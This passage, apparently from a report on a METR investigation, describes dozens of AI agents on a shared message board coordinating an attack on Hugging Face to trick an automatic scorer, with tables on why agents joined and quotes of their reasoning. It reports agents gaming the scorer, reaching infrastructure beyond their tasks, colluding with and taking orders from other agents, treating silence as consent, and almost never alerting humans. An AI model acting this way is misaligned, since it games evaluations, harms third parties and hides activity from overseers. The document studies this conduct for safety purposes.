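Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The agents with impossible tasks already had a common interest in tricking the automatic scorer, and they hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify why 100 participants joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, allowing more than one reason per participant.

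| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These labels, which METR did not inspect in detail, suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for a goal they already had. Delegation also helped spread the plan. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

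Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents already established on the board. The rise began when one agent showed that a method worked and another reproduced it. A strong tendency to follow the majority would cause such a jump, but so would hundreds of agents separately reading the same promising result. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by showing agents identical results but varying the number of other agents already taking part. The 90% figure excludes the many agents that never found the board, so it doesn't measure how willing the models were in general.

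#### A false belief that lasted and others that did not

The agents did share an important false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. They had concluded this from reading the paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents spent most of their effort from the evening of 9 July until the attack trying to get around it, even though they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

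This belief had a reasonable source outside the board, and the agents had little chance to correct it. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others how it had scored. The board's founder presented the belief as established fact to a newcomer with the same task, who became the coordinator with the large budget. From then on, hundreds of agents worked on plans that assumed the check was real.

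The belief also affected what agents would risk. Those that had seen an answer by a forbidden route called themselves "poisoned" and thought they could no longer pass. Others urged them to join experiments that would probably end their runs, arguing that they had nothing to lose. One poisoned agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Under OpenAI's actual scoring, seeing the answer had not lowered its score.

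Other false beliefs on the same board did not last. Agents noticed that their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. It lost support when other agents reported restarts without unusual memory use. Another agent predicted that the restarts would follow a regular cycle, and its peers soon showed it was wrong. Agents then built an automatic log of the restarts. Even so, one of those agents persuaded others to hurry their plans before a predicted wave of restarts, which did not arrive when expected.

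The difference arose because the agents could see restarts but not their own scores. Any agent could report a restart, so the agents soon had evidence against a bad theory about restarts. Discussion on the board did not keep those theories alive, but it also did not correct the belief about the scorer.

METR's findings are therefore mainly evidence of coordination on a shared aim. They show that a group can inherit a false belief and organise its work around it, but METR did not measure whether the agents became more certain of the belief by repeating it to each other. The clearest sign of double counting, though a small one, came when other agents began to post. The board's founder concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising how much its own messages had inspired them.

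#### Habits, vetoes and dissent

The board's customs developed partly because agents copied each other and partly because they faced the same problem. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox because the main list had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, seemingly on its own. The custom then began to spread. One agent looked at a mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and copied the pattern, and its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. When several agents run on the same model and face the same problem, a shared solution is weak evidence that they influenced each other unless someone can trace the copying, as METR could here.

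The messages were hard for people to read. The first request for help ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning the agent wanted ideas because the weakness it had to use didn't affect the rest of the program. Other agents often understood such messages at once. METR suggests that the agents shared enough context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. The board also limited the length of entries, which could explain the compression without any gradual language drift.

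Agents used the words "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop each other from damaging shared work. This sometimes worked. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. In another case, an agent gave the other agents about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent.

Few agents resisted the attack itself. METR describes one that recognised it as malicious and stayed out, and another that continued but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One dismissed the objection by citing both its impossible task and the behaviour of other agents: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

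METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and some saw no way to do it. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board, as if it had the authority to decide, but those posts reached only agents that were already involved.

These figures depend on more AI judgement than METR would have liked. Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The instances made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When METR asked for a second look at one deceptive act, another instance suggested that the concern was overstated, partly because the other agents on the board had approved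 the act.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. These two events, rather than disagreement among the agents, ended the attack. One of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another tested its access, found that it no longer worked, and posted on the board that this line of work could not continue.
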